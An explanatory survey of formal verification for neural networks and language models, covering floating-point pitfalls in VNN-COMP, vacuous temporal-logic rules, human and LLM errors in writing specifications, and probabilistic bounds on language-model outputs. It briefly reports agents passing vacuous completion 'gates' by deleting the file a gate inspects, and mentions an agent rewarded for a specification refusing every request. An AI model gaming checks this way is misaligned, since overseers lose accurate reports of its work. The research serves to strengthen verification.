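In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a problem that had not come up in earlier years. The same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the machines rounded differently. The organisers published two rankings, one with no tolerance and one that accepted violations to within a millionth. With the tolerance, 437 of SobolBox's answers counted as wrong, up from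 55 without it.

A tolerance can change the property being checked. The small network from the section on Reluplex computes ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), and its output provably never exceeds 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. The input a = 1.000001, b = 0 gives 1.000001. If the contest accepted inputs slightly outside the range, this input would count as a counterexample even though the proof is correct.

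Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification's input constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with fixed software versions. If the output is a violation, the counterexample overrules any "unsat" answer from other tools. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets its points, but no other tool loses any.

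The stricter check may have hurt NeuralSAT. Both years' reports list the same version of it, yet its penalties rose from 5 without tolerance in 2025 to 94 in 2026. Of those 94, 86 were on the sentence classifiers, which were in the main track both years. Neither report explains the increase.

Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 sets. α,β-CROWN won that contest too, with about 98% of the possible score in both years. Each set's score is relative to the best tool on that set, so the 98% means only that α,β-CROWN stayed ahead of the other tools. The largest network in both contests was VGGNet16.

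### Proofs over real numbers, networks that round

Many solvers treat a network as a function over exact real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers and rounds after each operation. Take a network that computes

`y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)`

for x between 0 and 20 million. In exact arithmetic y is always 1, so a solver can prove that y is at least 0.5. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. For that x the running network outputs 0, and the proved property fails.

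Rounding errors are usually far smaller than this and matter mainly when a proof leaves almost no margin. The shop could guard against them by proving that the "refuse" score is higher by at least 0.01, if someone has shown that rounding cannot shift the scores that much. PyRAT's developers say their tool remains sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the choice explicit. A user who writes `real` in a query, as in the example above, lets the solver reason in exact arithmetic and accepts that the verdict may not hold for the running program. A user who writes `float32` asks for a verdict about the rounded computation. Roy and colleagues included `real` because they thought it equally undesirable to exclude all the existing solvers that reason in exact arithmetic.

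### How large, and about what

VGGNet16, the largest network in the contest, has 138 million parameters. The 18 questions about it concern changes to a picture, and some allow only a single pixel to change. Llama2-7B, which Yang, Bhatt and colleagues trained with a model checker, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many, and was small for a language model even in 2023.

The gap is wider when language models, which are transformers, are compared only with the contest's transformers. The contest includes some image generators built on transformers, but none has more than 68 million parameters. Its vision transformer set uses two deliberately small networks, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Llama2-7B is about 90,000 times as large. Yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 questions about these small networks open and none of those about the much larger VGGNet16,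 so size is again a poor guide to difficulty.

Roughly half of the benchmarks in the main track test whether a classifier's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly. Others check that a prediction's error stays within a limit, or test a controller. One controller benchmark checks a property close to those written in temporal logic. It combines the controller, the equations of its surroundings and a proposed safe set in one network, then checks that every state in the set is safe and that no step leaves the set. These two input-output constraints make the set an inductive invariant, so a system that starts in it stays safe with no time limit.

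Only the sentence classifiers deal with language. Some recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and others recognise medical questions. A separate, much larger network first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers who proposed the set reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. This holds for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and fails somewhere in the other 662. The proofs cover only the small classifier, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

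## 2022 to 2026: whether the formula says what was meant

The 13 tools in the 2026 contest could give different answers to the same query, but none of them could check whether the query expressed what its author meant. If an engineer writes the limit rule with the last inequality reversed, a solver will return a correct answer for a formula the engineer didn't intend. Such mistakes are as old as specification languages, and some remedies date from the 1990s. In 2022 and 2023 researchers measured how often people misunderstand temporal formulas. Others have since measured how often language models get the meaning wrong when they translate English into a formal language.

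### Rules that hold because nothing happens

Suppose a programming error disables the refund tool, so the shop's agent never pays a refund. The notification rule `G(refund → F notify)` then holds on every run, because an if-then formula is true whenever its condition is false. A formula that is true for this kind of reason holds *vacuously*. The model checker reports only that the rule holds, which doesn't reveal that refunds have stopped working.

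Most model checkers give a counterexample when a formula fails but no further information when it holds, as Ben-David and Kupferman point out in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*. They describe the usual test for vacuity, which goes back to work by Beer and colleagues. A program replaces one part of the formula with `true` or `false`, whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the model checker again. If the harder formula also holds, the part made no difference to the verdict. For the notification rule, the replacements are:

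| Replacement | Harder formula | What it means if this also holds |
|---|---|---|
| `notify` becomes false | `G ¬refund` | no refund ever occurs |
| `refund` becomes true | `G F notify` | notifications keep coming, with or without refunds |

The test is useful even when it finds nothing wrong. If `G ¬refund` fails, the model checker returns a run that contains a refund. The original rule holds on every run, so this run also contains the notification, and a programmer can use it as an example of how the system satisfies the rule.

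The test needs only one extra check for each part that occurs once in the formula. *LASA* (2025), a paper on using language models to write security properties for chips, states that deciding whether a part affects the verdict is co-NP-complete when the part occurs several times in a CTL formula.

A vacuous result does not always point to a fault. In the earlier four-state description of the shop's agent without its retry loop, every run ends in `notified` and stays there, so `G F notify` holds and the test raises an alarm, although nothing is wrong. Ben-David and Kupferman describe a traffic light that turns green at regular intervals whether or not a car is waiting. The rule "every car eventually gets a green light" holds vacuously for that light, even though it is a sensible rule for traffic lights in general. Designers who see many such alarms start to ignore them all.

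Ben-David and Kupferman therefore rank the alarms. They calculate the probability that the harder formula holds on a random trace, in which each atomic proposition is true with probability ½ at each moment. The chance of seeing no refund for n moments is (½)^n, which approaches 0 as n grows, so `G ¬refund` has probability 0. `G F notify` has probability 1. A system that satisfies a formula of probability 0 behaves very unlike a random trace, so they rank that alarm first.

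The login rule `(¬read) W login` is an intermediate case. Replacing `login` with false produces `G ¬read`, which has probability 0. Replacing `read` with true produces a formula that requires a login at the first moment, which has probability ½. This second replacement would trigger an alarm if every session began with a login, and the shop would probably consider this harmless.

Calculating these probabilities exactly is PSPACE-complete, so Ben-David and Kupferman also propose a quick estimate that treats the parts of a formula as independent. If φ has probability p and ψ has probability q, the probability u of `φ U ψ` satisfies

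`u = q + (1 − q)·p·u`, so `u = q / (1 − (1 − q)·p)`

because either ψ is true now, or it is not, φ is true, and the same question arises at the next moment. For `(¬read) U login`, p and q are both ½ and u is ⅔. The estimate can be wrong when parts depend on each other. It gives `p ∧ ¬p` a probability of ¼, though the formula can never be true.

Whether a rule holds vacuously on a recorded run depends on what the run contains. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies the idea of vacuity to measured signals, using a rule that every request in the first 5 time units gets an acknowledgement within 10. A trace without a request satisfies this rule whatever the acknowledgement signal does. The shop should therefore be cautious about a report that 1,000 finished sessions obeyed the notification rule, because if only 12 of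 them contained a refund, the evidence comes from those 12.

Checks on language-model agents can be vacuous too. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined their own catalogue of "gates", programs that decide whether an agent has finished a task. An agent can pass a vacuous gate by deleting the file that the gate should inspect. They found 47 vacuous gates in code that had already passed review, although the paper gives the number of tasks examined as 69 in one place and 57 in another. One gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from its own list of references, so it never examined an invented case from a law report that was not on the list.

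After repairing the gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 deliberately damaged results, and the gates accepted none. When they damaged results in new ways without changing the gates, the gates accepted 23.3% of them. The first tests had guided the repairs, so passing them was weak evidence that the gates would catch other kinds of damage.

A formula can also be wrong without being vacuous. `G(refund → X notify)` requires a notification at the moment right after a refund, which the shop never asked for. The formula may still pass a vacuity test, because refunds occur and notifications affect whether it holds.

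### Ready-made formulas

As an early remedy, *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) catalogued common requirements with ready-made formulas in several logics, so that people didn't have to write them from scratch. The user first chooses a pattern, such as *response* (one event always leads to another), which fits the notification rule, or *precedence* (one event has to come before another), which fits the login rule. The user then chooses one of five *scopes*, which set the part of the run where the pattern applies: the whole run, before an event, after an event, between two events, or after one event until another.

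The last two sound almost the same, but the difference can matter. Suppose the shop forbids reads while a customer is logged out:

```
between logout and login:
  G((logout ∧ ¬login ∧ F login) → (¬read U login))

after logout until login:
  G((logout ∧ ¬login) → (¬read W login))
```

In the session {login}, {logout}, {read}, with no later events, the agent opens the record of a customer who has left. This violates the lower formula but satisfies the upper one, which applies only if the customer logs in again. A shop that chose the upper formula would miss reads that follow a customer's final logout, which are probably the ones it cares about most.

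Dwyer and colleagues later studied more than 600 specifications and found that over 94% were instances of the patterns in their short catalogue. More than 70% were either response properties or conditions that must hold throughout. These figures don't show how many of the specifications expressed what their writers meant.

### How well people read and write formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tried to find out whether people's LTL formulas mean what they intended. Two of them had attended a robotics talk that began with a short introduction to LTL containing a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

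They ran four rounds of surveys over two years. The first, with 90 students, served to find questions that people often got wrong. They then put a selection of these to 57 students on an applied logic course, 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. These are the shares of wrong translations:

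| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Participants found writing formulas harder than reading them or judging traces, but someone has to write the formula before a model checker can be used.

The most common writing error was to leave out a G. Without it, the notification rule becomes `refund → F notify`, which applies only to the first moment of a session. The shop's agent always starts in a state without a refund, so the shortened rule holds on every run, including the one that retries the message forever. A vacuity test flags the shortened rule, because replacing `notify` with false gives `¬refund`, which is also true at the first moment of every run.

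People reading formulas often mistook U (until) for W (weak until). Half of the 57 students, nine of the 11 in the last round and two of the researchers made this mistake. For example, someone might read `(¬read) U login` as "no read before login" and miss that it also requires a login to happen eventually.

Some wrong answers came from ambiguous wording in the English questions. For "Blue will turn on", the expected formula was `F blue`, which is already true if the blue light is on now. Some students wrote a formula that requires the light to be off first and on later, which Greenman and colleagues call a reasonable reading. They found 18 answers of this type among the 57 students. After they reworded the questions, they found only one among the researchers.

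The paper wrongly describes `G(red) U ¬red`, which several participants wrote, as unsatisfiable, a small error of the kind it studies. Any trace that begins with the red light off satisfies the formula, because U allows its second part to be true immediately, in which case the first part never has to hold.

The error rates may not be typical of professional work, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already caused trouble and told the 57 students to check only the syntax of their formulas. Engineers can also run a formula on examples and notice when the results look wrong.

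In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) studied a different task, in which people judge whether a finished specification will work as intended. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal formulas are easy for people to interpret, but none had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

Their experiment had 62 participants, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Each saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, with a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's movements. There were three possible answers:

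- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game for blue.
- No plan can satisfy the specification.
- Some plan satisfies the specification and lets blue lose.

Participants averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The first answer was correct for the half of the specifications that were valid, so someone who always gave it would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the average participant.

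Participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A model checker instead looks for one losing plan. The human bias is dangerous in a safety check because it leads people to approve specifications that permit failures.

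Unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. The specifications came as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants practised on all three beforehand, and the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat (its correlation with score was 0.28), but the familiar participants were just as confident when wrong as when right.

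Siu and colleagues do not use the results to predict how well people would check real robots, because the task was new to every participant and a wrong answer lost them only 67 cents. Human judgement is also indispensable only when the goal exists solely in someone's head. In this experiment the goal of the game was as precise as the specification, so a program could have answered every question.

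One of their suggestions is to show people example runs together with the specification. Model-checking methods can choose useful examples by searching for a trace that satisfies one candidate formula and violates another. For `(¬read) U login` and `(¬read) W login`, the search would find a session in which nothing ever happens. Someone who knows no logic can then say whether a customer who never logs in breaks the rule.

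### Translation by language models

Language models can write a formula directly from an English sentence. Dantas and colleagues describe several tools for this. NL2LTL (2023) asks a language model to pick one of a fixed set of templates, much like the patterns of 1999, and fill in the events. Another tool from 2023, nl2spec, lets the language model write any formula but also asks it to show which part of the sentence led to which part of the formula. For the notification rule, the list might look like this:

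| Words | Translation |
|---|---|
| "the customer eventually gets a notification" | `F notify` |
| "if there is a refund, the customer eventually gets a notification" | `refund → F notify` |
| "after every refund" | `G(refund → F notify)` |

The user can correct, delete or add a line, and the language model translates the sentence again with the corrected list. If the G were missing, the user could notice that nothing in the formula corresponds to "every". Checking each line is easier than judging the whole formula at once, but the user still has to understand the pieces.

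A translation is syntactically correct if a program can read it, and semantically correct if it has the intended meaning. Dantas and colleagues report that leading language models produce syntactically valid LTL more than 90% of the time. The clearest figures they cite for semantic correctness are much lower. They come from the Planetarium benchmark, which concerns PDDL, a language for describing the objects, starting situation and goal of a planning task. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its descriptions were equivalent to the correct one. The best fine-tuned language model reached 34.2%.

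These numbers don't carry over directly to temporal logic. A PDDL description lists many facts, and one wrong fact makes the whole description wrong, whereas a rule like the shop's is a single short formula. GPT-4o is also from 2024, and newer language models may do much better. For LTL, Dantas and colleagues say that breaking a long requirement into simpler pieces reduces semantic errors, and that no study reports an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. The true rate for current systems is therefore unknown.

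Benchmarks can measure semantic correctness because they include a correct formula to compare with. For LTL, a program can recognise a correct translation that is written differently from the reference, by checking that no trace satisfies one formula and violates the other. A shop writing a new rule has no correct formula to compare with. It can compare several translations with each other, but they may all contain the same mistake.

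A correct final answer does not show that the translation was right. In one study that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-5 translated written plans into transition systems and temporal formulas for a model checker. It decided whether plans met their requirements with an F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, of 96.3%, but nobody had checked whether the transition systems meant the same as the plans.

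Often the English sentence doesn't contain enough information to determine a formula. *SoK* discusses the similar problem of putting a public claim into a form that fact-checkers can test. Existing software can replace "he" with a name, but the claim may also leave unclear which period, population or measure it refers to. None of the 121 works that *SoK* classifies formally specifies this step. The shop's notification rule similarly doesn't specify how soon the notification must come or whether one message may cover two refunds, so a translator that doesn't ask will have to guess.

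### Whether the most important properties can be written at all

Someone at the shop can answer those questions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, is much more ambitious because it seeks guarantees for AI systems in general, including very capable ones.

The argument for such guarantees is that a proof, unlike any number of tests, covers every situation the world model allows. If the world model includes probabilities, the proof can put an upper limit on the chance of a violation. A much simpler program can check the proof, so people don't have to trust whoever produced it, even if it was another AI system. The assumptions are written down, so outsiders can challenge them before anyone uses the system.

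Critics answer that a proof is only as good as its specification, and that *harm*, the thing people most want to rule out, has no agreed formal definition. One natural definition is that an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. But if an agent wrongly deletes a customer's account that a faulty clean-up program would have deleted a moment later anyway, the agent did no harm by this definition. An alternative is to compare the customer's position before and after the action. That gives the right answer for the deleted account, but an agent that withholds a refund the shop owes would then do no harm, because the customer's position hasn't changed. A program could check actions against either definition, but people would have to decide which one to use.

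Supporters can reply that a specification can forbid particular harms without defining harm. For example, the aircraft engineers required the network never to recommend "clear of conflict" in a head-on approach. A specification can also set rules about procedure. Fact-checking has no formal definition of a correct verdict, but *SoK* points out that four of the five commitments in fact-checkers' professional code govern how they work. They must, for example, disclose their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. A program could verify much of this without knowing what is true.

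The reply is sound but incomplete. A list of forbidden harms doesn't protect against a harm that nobody listed, and a fact-checker can follow every procedure and still reach the wrong verdict. *SoK* proposes a formal criterion for a good justification, that the evidence must logically entail it, and acknowledges that this is stricter than what the profession requires. Such substitutes are also risky when training rewards an AI system for satisfying them, as in the earlier examples of the agent that refuses every request and the car that never moves.

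A separate objection to the world model is that no one can fully describe how customers, markets or governments will react to an AI system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires only a description that includes too much rather than too little, which is enough to prove the login rule from the permission code.

The same approach works badly for effects on people. Suppose the rule is that no message from the agent ever leads a customer to lose money. If the description lets customers react in any way, every message has some possible reaction that loses the customer money, and only an agent that never sends a message satisfies the rule. To prove that a useful agent satisfies it, someone has to exclude some reactions, and the guarantee then depends on that person's judgement of how customers behave.

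Supporters could instead assign probabilities to the reactions and use monitors to raise an alarm when an assumption fails. But the probabilities would have to come from past behaviour, and customers may behave differently with a new kind of agent. An alarm may also come after the money has gone. The case for guarantees is therefore weak where the danger lies in what people do after reading a text, and much stronger where every dangerous action passes through a component that engineers can describe exactly, such as payment software or a valve.

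Developers who give up on formulas still face the problem of stating requirements. Dantas and colleagues contrast formal specifications with Constitutional AI, a training method that uses a list of principles in English, 58 by their count. A language model can apply such principles to situations that nobody foresaw, which a fixed formula can't do. But nobody can prove that the model complies with any of them, and two principles may conflict without anyone noticing, whereas a program could find a conflict between two LTL formulas.

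Human review would be a weak safeguard for a formal specification of this scope. The specifications in the capture-the-flag experiment had only 17 to 49 symbols, yet participants approved most of those that allowed blue to lose. A specification for a general AI system would be far longer, and its reviewers would have no list of correct answers to check their own against.

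## 2025 to 2026: temporal logic over the text a language model can produce

A language model provides the probabilities that a Markov chain needs, so nobody has to estimate them, as someone did for the shop's refund messages. The model produces text one *token* (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and before each token it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities.

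Text generation can be described as a Markov chain in which each state is a possible text so far, or *prefix*. Each step adds one token, with the probability that the language model calculated for it. These probabilities depend only on the current state, as a Markov chain requires, because the state contains the model's entire input. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

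In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat a language model as a Markov chain and prove that the chain has finitely many states, because the model's vocabulary and the amount of text it can read at once are both finite. But by their count, the chain for GPT-3 (2020) has about 10^9632 possible steps between states. Even short answers are too numerous to list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^23 texts of five tokens.

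The size of this tree of texts does not depend on the model's number of parameters, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) note in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. A checker only has to run the network once for each prefix it extends, so it can handle far larger networks than the solvers in VNN-COMP, which reason about a network's internal calculations.

### Keeping the likely tokens

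*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presented LLMChecker, a tool that builds only the likely part of the tree. At each prefix, it keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α or it has kept k tokens. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state, which the chain never leaves.

Suppose α is 0.8 and the most probable tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15. LLMChecker keeps these three and assigns the remaining probability of 0.15 to the terminal state. It doesn't rescale the kept probabilities to sum to 1, so every kept text has the same probability as in the full tree.

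The method depends on a few tokens having most of the probability. On 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens together had an average probability above 90% for the Gemma models. Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same total.

The labelling function is a program that gives each text a whole number, such as a score for sentiment or for the balance of male and female terms. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of a PCTL property. Here are some of the results:

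| Start of the text | Property | Language model | New tokens | States | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lolita, light of my life," | similarity to the novel above 90 at the fifth token | Gemma-2B | 5 | 1,843 | 0.06 |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | the same | Gemma-7B | 5 | 1,823 | 0.33 |
| "The player won because" | leans male at some point | Mistral-7B | 5 | 255,085 | 0.0365 |
| "The player won because" | leans female at some point | Mistral-7B | 5 | 260,351 | 0.0030 |
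| "Our story" | readability above a limit throughout | Gemma-2B | 10 | 3,906 | 0.0158 |

The temporal operator matters even in texts this short. If the gender score is the number of male terms minus the number of female terms, a text that contains "he" and then "she" ends with a score of 0. It still satisfies `F gender > 0`, because the score was 1 after "he". The formula for the novel also requires `step = 5`, so it applies only to the score of the complete text.

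The checks were slow; the first Mistral result took more than 13 hours for five tokens. The tree may also omit most of the probability. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), who use the same pruning rule in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, show that the kept texts of length L have a total probability of at least α^L, unless the limit k takes effect first. For "Our story", α was 0.6 and L was 10, which guarantees only 0.6%, and even that may not hold because k was only 3. The result of 0.0158 is therefore little evidence about the full range of stories.

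A result of 0 also needs careful interpretation. For the prompt "The player won because", BERT and Gemma-7B had probability 0 of leaning male and 0 of leaning female. But Gross and colleagues report that neither model produced useful text for this prompt, so a rule against gender bias would hold vacuously.

### An interval for the true probability

A year later the same three researchers, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, used the pruned probability to calculate how far the result could be from the truth. Their program follows a token only if its probability is at least 0.5%. It abandons a path when the path's total probability falls below 0.0001, and it stops after 20 tokens. Every path ends in one of four terminal states, also called absorbing states:

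| Absorbing state | What ends there |
|---|---|
| `success` | complete texts in the required format |
| `low_prob` | unlikely tokens and unlikely paths |
| `invalid` | texts that break the required format |
| `truncated` | texts still unfinished at the depth limit |

The program passes the chain to the model checker PRISM with queries such as `P=?[F success]`, which returns a probability instead of comparing it with a bound. Each step makes the text longer, so the chain has no cycles except at its ends, and PRISM can compute each probability in one backward pass through the tree. The four probabilities must add up to 1, which provides a check.

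Suppose the shop's language model writes a plan for a session, with one token per step and `end` to finish. The property is that the plan is complete and obeys the login rule. The first token is `login` with probability 0.60, `read` with 0.30 and `end` with 0.05. After `login`, the next token is `read` with probability 0.90 and `end` with 0.05. After `read`, the next token is always `end`. All other tokens are too unlikely to keep.

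| Text | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `login`, `read`, `end` | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 | satisfies |
| `login`, `end` | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 | satisfies |
| `end` | 0.05 | satisfies |
| `read`, `end` | 0.30 | violates |
| any other first token | 0.05 | pruned |
| `login`, then any other token | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 | pruned |

Kept plans that satisfy the property have a total probability of 0.62, kept plans that violate it have 0.30, and the pruned text has 0.08. The true probability of satisfying the property is therefore between 0.62, if none of the pruned text satisfies it, and 0.70, if all of it does.

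Spieker and colleagues prove the general form of this argument for any property φ that only complete texts can satisfy:

```
P_kept(φ) ≤ P_true(φ) ≤ P_kept(φ) + P(low_prob) + P(invalid) + P(truncated)
```

The first inequality holds because the language model can produce every kept text, and each keeps its original probability. The second allows for the worst case, in which all the diverted text satisfies φ. If no later token can repair a format error, P(invalid) can be left out of the sum.

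The interval is not always narrow enough to decide a PCTL requirement. In the example, "at least 0.60" holds, "at least 0.75" fails, and "at least 0.65" remains undecided. The program can narrow the interval by exploring the most probable pruned branches further.

A labeller that also judges unfinished texts could sometimes narrow the interval without more exploration. If the shop cares only about the login rule and not about whether the plan ends, the last row of the table already satisfies the rule because it begins with a login, and the interval becomes 0.65 to 0.70. Nazeri and colleagues use the same idea for harmful text. Once a prefix is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful without exploring any of them.

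### Plans for making a part

In their first case study, Spieker and colleagues examine a small network they had helped to develop, which plans how to manufacture a part. Its input describes six features of the part, such as geometry and tolerance. Its output is one or more sequences of operations, such as milling and grinding. The network has the same design as the language model GPT-2, but its vocabulary has only 53 tokens.

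By convention, each sequence starts with exactly one shaping operation (`primary`), followed by any number of refining operations (`secondary`) and then any number of finishing operations. In LTLf the rule could be written as

`primary ∧ ¬X F primary ∧ G(finishing → G ¬secondary)`

PCTL doesn't allow a formula with nested temporal operators like this inside a single probability operator. But each state contains the whole text, so ordinary code can check the order of a complete plan and label its state `ordered` or `misordered`. PRISM then only has to compute `P=?[F ordered]`. The correctness of the temporal part depends on the labelling code.

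The researchers compared eight versions of the network, trained on 1% to 70% of the 7,840 possible parts, and built a chain for every part in each version's test set. They also calculated *population coverage*, the share of test parts for which the kept, correctly ordered plans have a total probability of at least 0.90:

| Training data | Test accuracy | Mean probability of kept valid plans | Coverage of the ordering rule |
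|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| 5% | 96.1% | 0.629 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 0.252 |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 0.576 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 0.971 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 1.000 |

Test accuracy depends only on the plan produced by choosing the most likely token at each step. It reached 100% with 15% of the data, but the valid plans kept for that version had a total probability of only 0.907. The other 0.093 was on low-probability branches. A program that samples tokens according to their probabilities would enter one of those branches about once in eleven plans. Those plans would not necessarily be wrong, because the branches were not followed to the end.

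Lowering the threshold closed only a small part of the gap. On 200 parts, reducing the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.01% raised the kept probability for the 70% version from about 0.975 to 0.981. The researchers attribute the remaining 1.9% to valid alternative plans that are individually unlikely. They may be right, but their experiment can't confirm it because unexplored branches have no labels.

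The reported coverage is also a lower bound on the true share of parts that meet the requirement, because if the kept probability for a part is at least 0.90, so is the true probability.

Coverage rose from 0.252 to 0.971 between 10% and 30% of the data because the network put less probability on pruned branches. The rise does not show that the network learned to order operations over that range. From 10% onwards, no kept plan for any test part broke the rule, so the probability of a kept ordered plan equalled the probability of any kept valid plan. The 10% version may already have met the requirement for every part, but the larger training set made it possible to certify this for almost all of them.

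A violation among the kept plans proves that the network can produce a misordered plan. For the 1% version, the most likely example starts with grinding, a finishing operation, and has probability 0.0035. A standard shortest-path search can find such an example if each step has length −log p, where p is the step's probability, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. But finding no violation among the kept plans does not rule out violations in the pruned text. The mean probability of a misordered plan could still be as high as 0.093 for the 15% version and 0.026 for the 70% version.

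All these results are for one setting of the *temperature*, which controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. At temperatures up to 1, coverage for the 30% and 70% versions stayed at 0.97 or above, but it fell sharply at 1.3.

Following the ordering rule is also weak evidence that a plan is right for the part. If one plan satisfies a property with probability p, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − (1 − p)^10. For the 1% version at temperature 0.5, the average chance that at least one of ten plans followed the ordering rule was 1.00 after rounding. The chance that at least one was correct was 0.56, compared with 0.47 for the single plan made from the most likely tokens.

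### Molecules that are complete but impossible

In the planning study, the network had learned the output format almost perfectly. The second case study uses a property that the format doesn't guarantee. A network with 87 million parameters writes molecules in SMILES, which represents a molecule as a line of characters. `C1CC1` is a ring of three carbon atoms, and the two 1s mark where the ring closes. `C1CC` is a finished string, but no molecule corresponds to it because its ring never closes. The labeller is RDKit, a chemistry program that checks ring closures and the number of bonds on each atom.

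Spieker and colleagues built a chain for each of 200 short prompts, such as a single atom. The larger vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens made the chains much bigger, averaging 13,150 states compared with 18 for the best-trained planner. Each chain took about eight minutes to build on average.

For 90 prompts, the kept texts included at least one chemically valid molecule. Across these prompts, the mean probability was 0.248 for complete strings and 0.084 for valid molecules, so about two thirds of the probability on complete strings belonged to invalid molecules. For 94 other prompts, all the complete strings were invalid, and for the remaining 16 the program kept no complete strings.

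The two-thirds figure covers only about a quarter of the probability, because the rest was pruned or unfinished. The kept invalid strings account for 0.248 − 0.084 = 0.164 of the probability, so the true mean probability of a valid molecule for the 90 prompts could be anywhere from 0.084 to 1 − 0.164 = 0.836. The likely strings that finish within 20 tokens may also differ from the molecules the network usually writes. The paper states that for 110 prompts no valid molecule "is ever produced", but the check shows this only for the kept strings.

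### Counting samples instead

The usual alternative is to generate many answers to the same prompt and count the violations. This also gives an interval, but one that holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method for such counts. At 99% confidence, if n independent samples contain no violation, the upper limit on the violation probability is 1 − 0.005^(1/n):

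| Samples without a violation | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.53% |
| 10,000 | 0.053% |

For the best-trained planner, pruning left an average of 2.6% of the probability unexplored. About 200 clean samples for a part would give the same limit, but only statistically, while the tree gives it with certainty. The tree also takes less computation, because it had only 18 states on average, while sampling needs a run of the network for every token of every plan. However, taking more samples keeps lowering the statistical limit, whereas lowering the pruning threshold hardly reduced the unexplored probability.

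Sampling is less useful for proving that a rare violation is possible, because the lower limit on its probability stays at 0 until one appears. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found requests for which a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. They reduce the number needed by sampling from a version of the language model altered to misbehave more often, then correcting for the change, which gives an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound.

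A search of the tree can instead look for harmful text directly. Nazeri and colleagues use signals inside the network to choose which branches to explore. If the signals are misleading, the search may find nothing, but its lower bound is still correct because it adds up only the probabilities of texts the labeller marked as harmful.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compared the two approaches on language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Their program, BEAVER, always explores the most probable unresolved prefix next and computes both an upper and a lower bound, without using temporal logic. The rival program samples complete answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the different ones it finds, so its bounds are certain too. For Llama-3.3-70B, both programs tried to decide whether each of 300 prompts produced non-toxic text with probability at least 0.9:

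| Result for Llama-3.3-70B | BEAVER | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| proved to be below 0.9 | 279 | 34 |
| proved to be at least 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| undecided | 20 | 266 |
| mean runs of the network per prompt | 511 | 2,328 |

Sampling repeatedly draws answers it has already counted, and it provides no information until an answer is complete. BEAVER's advantage was smaller for insecure code, where it proved 155 prompts to be below 0.9 and sampling proved 130.

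### Longer answers, other prompts and the labeller

BEAVER shows that network size is no longer the main obstacle. The two studies with PCTL used language models of at most 7 billion parameters, and much smaller ones in 2026. Answer length is a harder limit. If a program keeps 99% of the probability at every token, it keeps about 82% after 20 tokens and less than 1% after 500, at which point the interval covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Wadhwa and colleagues limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens.

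Many language models also write long reasoning before they answer. In a separate test, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and computed bounds only for the answer that followed. Those bounds apply only to the sampled reasoning, since another sample may lead to a different answer.

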